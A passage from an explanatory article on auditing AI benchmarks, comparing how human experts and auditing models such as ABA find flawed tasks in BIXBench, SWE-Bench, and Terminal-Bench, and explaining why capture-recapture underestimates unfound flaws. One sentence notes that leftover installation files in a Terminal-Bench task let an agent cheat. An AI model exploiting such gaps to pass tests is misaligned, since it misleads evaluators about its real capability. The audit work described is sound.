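Several models often reported the same problem, so the 51 exact matches cover only 20 issues and the 24 strong signs cover only five tasks. One is the task with the dropped samples. In another, the grader removes a minus sign, and in a third, it has a numeric range reversed. The fourth asks about a jackdaw, but the expected answer seems to belong to a zebra finch. Tu and colleagues call these possible inconsistencies, not confirmed defects. They still suggest that models notice clerical faults that experts overlook when focused on the science.

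The number of findings hardly distinguishes bad tasks from good ones. Each model reported about 1.9 findings per task on the 17 tasks that the experts had revised and about 1.3 on the 33 they had not.

Sorting the 272 unmatched findings took under an hour, or about 13 seconds each, because each one cites the lines it concerns. Sorting that quickly could have missed a real specification gap among the 112 generic complaints about scoring, the largest group of dismissals. The findings that the Veritas refuter rejected as intended design could also include a real gap.

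### An auditor for any benchmark

ABA (Auto Benchmark Audit), which TestJack's developers cite, uses an agent instead of a single prompt. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), a different group from BenchJack's developers, describe it in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Claude Code opens the task's files and looks for gaps between what the prompt tells a solver and what the tests require. To judge severity, it considers whether most of five hypothetical competent developers who see only the prompt could write an answer that passes the tests. In a second mode, it also reads transcripts of agents' attempts.

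Working from files alone, ABA found major flaws in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at about $0.60 a task. People reviewed a sample of 56 of these findings and confirmed 73% as stated, or 91% counting those that were partly correct. When both tools used the same model, ABA matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues and BenchGuard matched 13.

ABA also examined all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, including the 445 that OpenAI's filter had passed. It found major flaws in 85 and only minor ones in another 142. These 227 tasks are 31% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, but the two lists may overlap very little, and OpenAI does not compare them. Wang and colleagues have released their finding for every task, so anyone with OpenAI's list could count how many of the 227 are outside the 286 that the filter did not pass, and have engineers check those.

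On SWE-bench Verified, people found more flawed tasks than ABA did. OpenAI's engineers identified 82 among the 138 tasks that they reviewed in early 2026. ABA, which only read files, flagged 57 among all 500 tasks, so it missed at least 25 that the engineers found. The engineers may have used a stricter standard, though, and ABA did flag the two tasks that OpenAI described in detail, one from Pylint and one from SymPy.

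Access to transcripts seems to matter as much as whether a person or a machine does the audit. Wang and colleagues audited seven benchmarks both with transcripts and from files alone. On average, the file-only audit reproduced about half of the major findings from the audit with transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, people confirmed 23 of 25 major findings made with transcripts.

### Repairs to Terminal-Bench

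The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 spent an average of three hours of human review on each task, according to *every benchmark is broken*. Its maintainers later repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, and *Benchmarks as Software* reports that an AI audit was the first to identify 14 of them. Reviewers could not have prevented all 28 repairs, because 12 of the tasks had drifted, meaning that a package or web page they rely on had changed after release.

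The researchers then measured how well the audit agreed with the final list, with web search switched off so that it could not read public bug reports. The published rates imply that the audit flagged 20 of the 28 repaired tasks, missed the other eight, and flagged 15 that the maintainers left unchanged. Because the audit had helped to build the list, even perfect agreement would not have been independent evidence.

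ABA provides a second comparison on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues extracted 21 issues from a set of fixes that the maintainers had proposed. By reading transcripts, ABA matched 14 of them exactly and three partly. According to the researchers' notes, the fixes do not address one of the 14, so 13 exact matches out of 20 may be a fairer count.

ABA missed four issues. In one task, for example, installation files left in the environment let an agent cheat. In another, the test rejected software built with one of two valid tools. ABA also reported major flaws in seven tasks that the maintainers' fixes did not cover. In a hand review, eight of its 11 findings on those tasks were judged correct and one partly correct.

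ABA's developers stress that the benchmark's maintainers worked without seeing ABA's findings, but the maintainers used their own AI audit for version 2.1. If the fixes came from that audit, some of ABA's matches show agreement between two models rather than between a model and a person.

*AgentSuite* (2026) introduces another auditor, COBA, which combines fixed rules with review by a language model to look for mismatches between the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer and the scoring rules. According to the project's lay summary, COBA closely matches expert reviewers and also finds problems that are hard to catch by hand, but the summary gives no figures for either claim. The two claims partly conflict, because each problem that COBA finds and the experts miss lowers its measured agreement with them.

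### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

All of these comparisons count flaws that a person or a machine noticed. Capture-recapture, the formula that gave implausible totals for the websites in Finifter and Wagner's study, estimates the rest. It assumes that the model is equally good at finding the flaws that people found and the flaws that they missed. With N for the unknown total, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers that people and the model find, and m for the number that both find, that means

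m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N, and so N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

In a made-up example, a set of graders has 100 flaws. Anyone who compares the files carefully can see 60 of them, and the other 40 are requirements that the authors never wrote down.

| | Visible in the files | Never written down | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that exist | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| People find | 45 | 4 | 49 |
| The model finds | 36 | 2 | 38 |
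| Both find | 27 | 0 | 27 |

For the visible flaws alone, the formula gives the correct total, 45 × 36 / 27 = 60. But the auditor cannot tell the two kinds apart and must use the combined counts, which give 49 × 38 / 27 ≈ 69. People and the model have found 60 different flaws between them, so the auditor concludes that about nine remain, when there are 40.

The estimate is too low because both methods are weak on the same flaws. People find 49% of all the flaws and the model finds 38%, so if the two were independent, both would find 0.49 × 0.38, or about 19%. They actually share 27%, because most of what either finds comes from the easy group. In general,

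estimate / true number = p₁ · p₂ / p₁₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each method finds and p₁₂ is the share that both find. Here that is 0.186 / 0.27, or 0.69. With the websites the error probably ran the other way.

When people and models both read a task's files, they are likely to miss some of the same flaws, since neither can see what the author failed to write down. Strong agreement between reviewers doesn't rule this out. *Benchmarks as Software* reports a κ of 0.80 between Claude Code's and Codex's judgments of the main defect in each Terminal-Bench task, but notes that this measures consistency, not correctness.

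The SWE-Bench Pro audit cannot support such an estimate. Both reviews flagged between 163 and 200 of the same tasks, so the formula gives a total of 249 to 306 broken tasks, and the upper figure exceeds the 286 tasks that both reviews searched. Even a valid estimate would not cover the 445 tasks outside that pool.

The formula gives a neater estimate for BIXBench, but it is no easier to trust. The experts found 24 issues, and the five models matched 20 of them. If the five further problems that the models reported are all real, the models found 25, and the formula gives 24 × 25 / 20 = 30. People and models found 29 between them, so one flaw would remain undiscovered in the 50 tasks. But the one-hour sorting that produced those five problems also discarded 112 complaints about scoring. If none of the five is real, the formula gives 24, the number the experts found.
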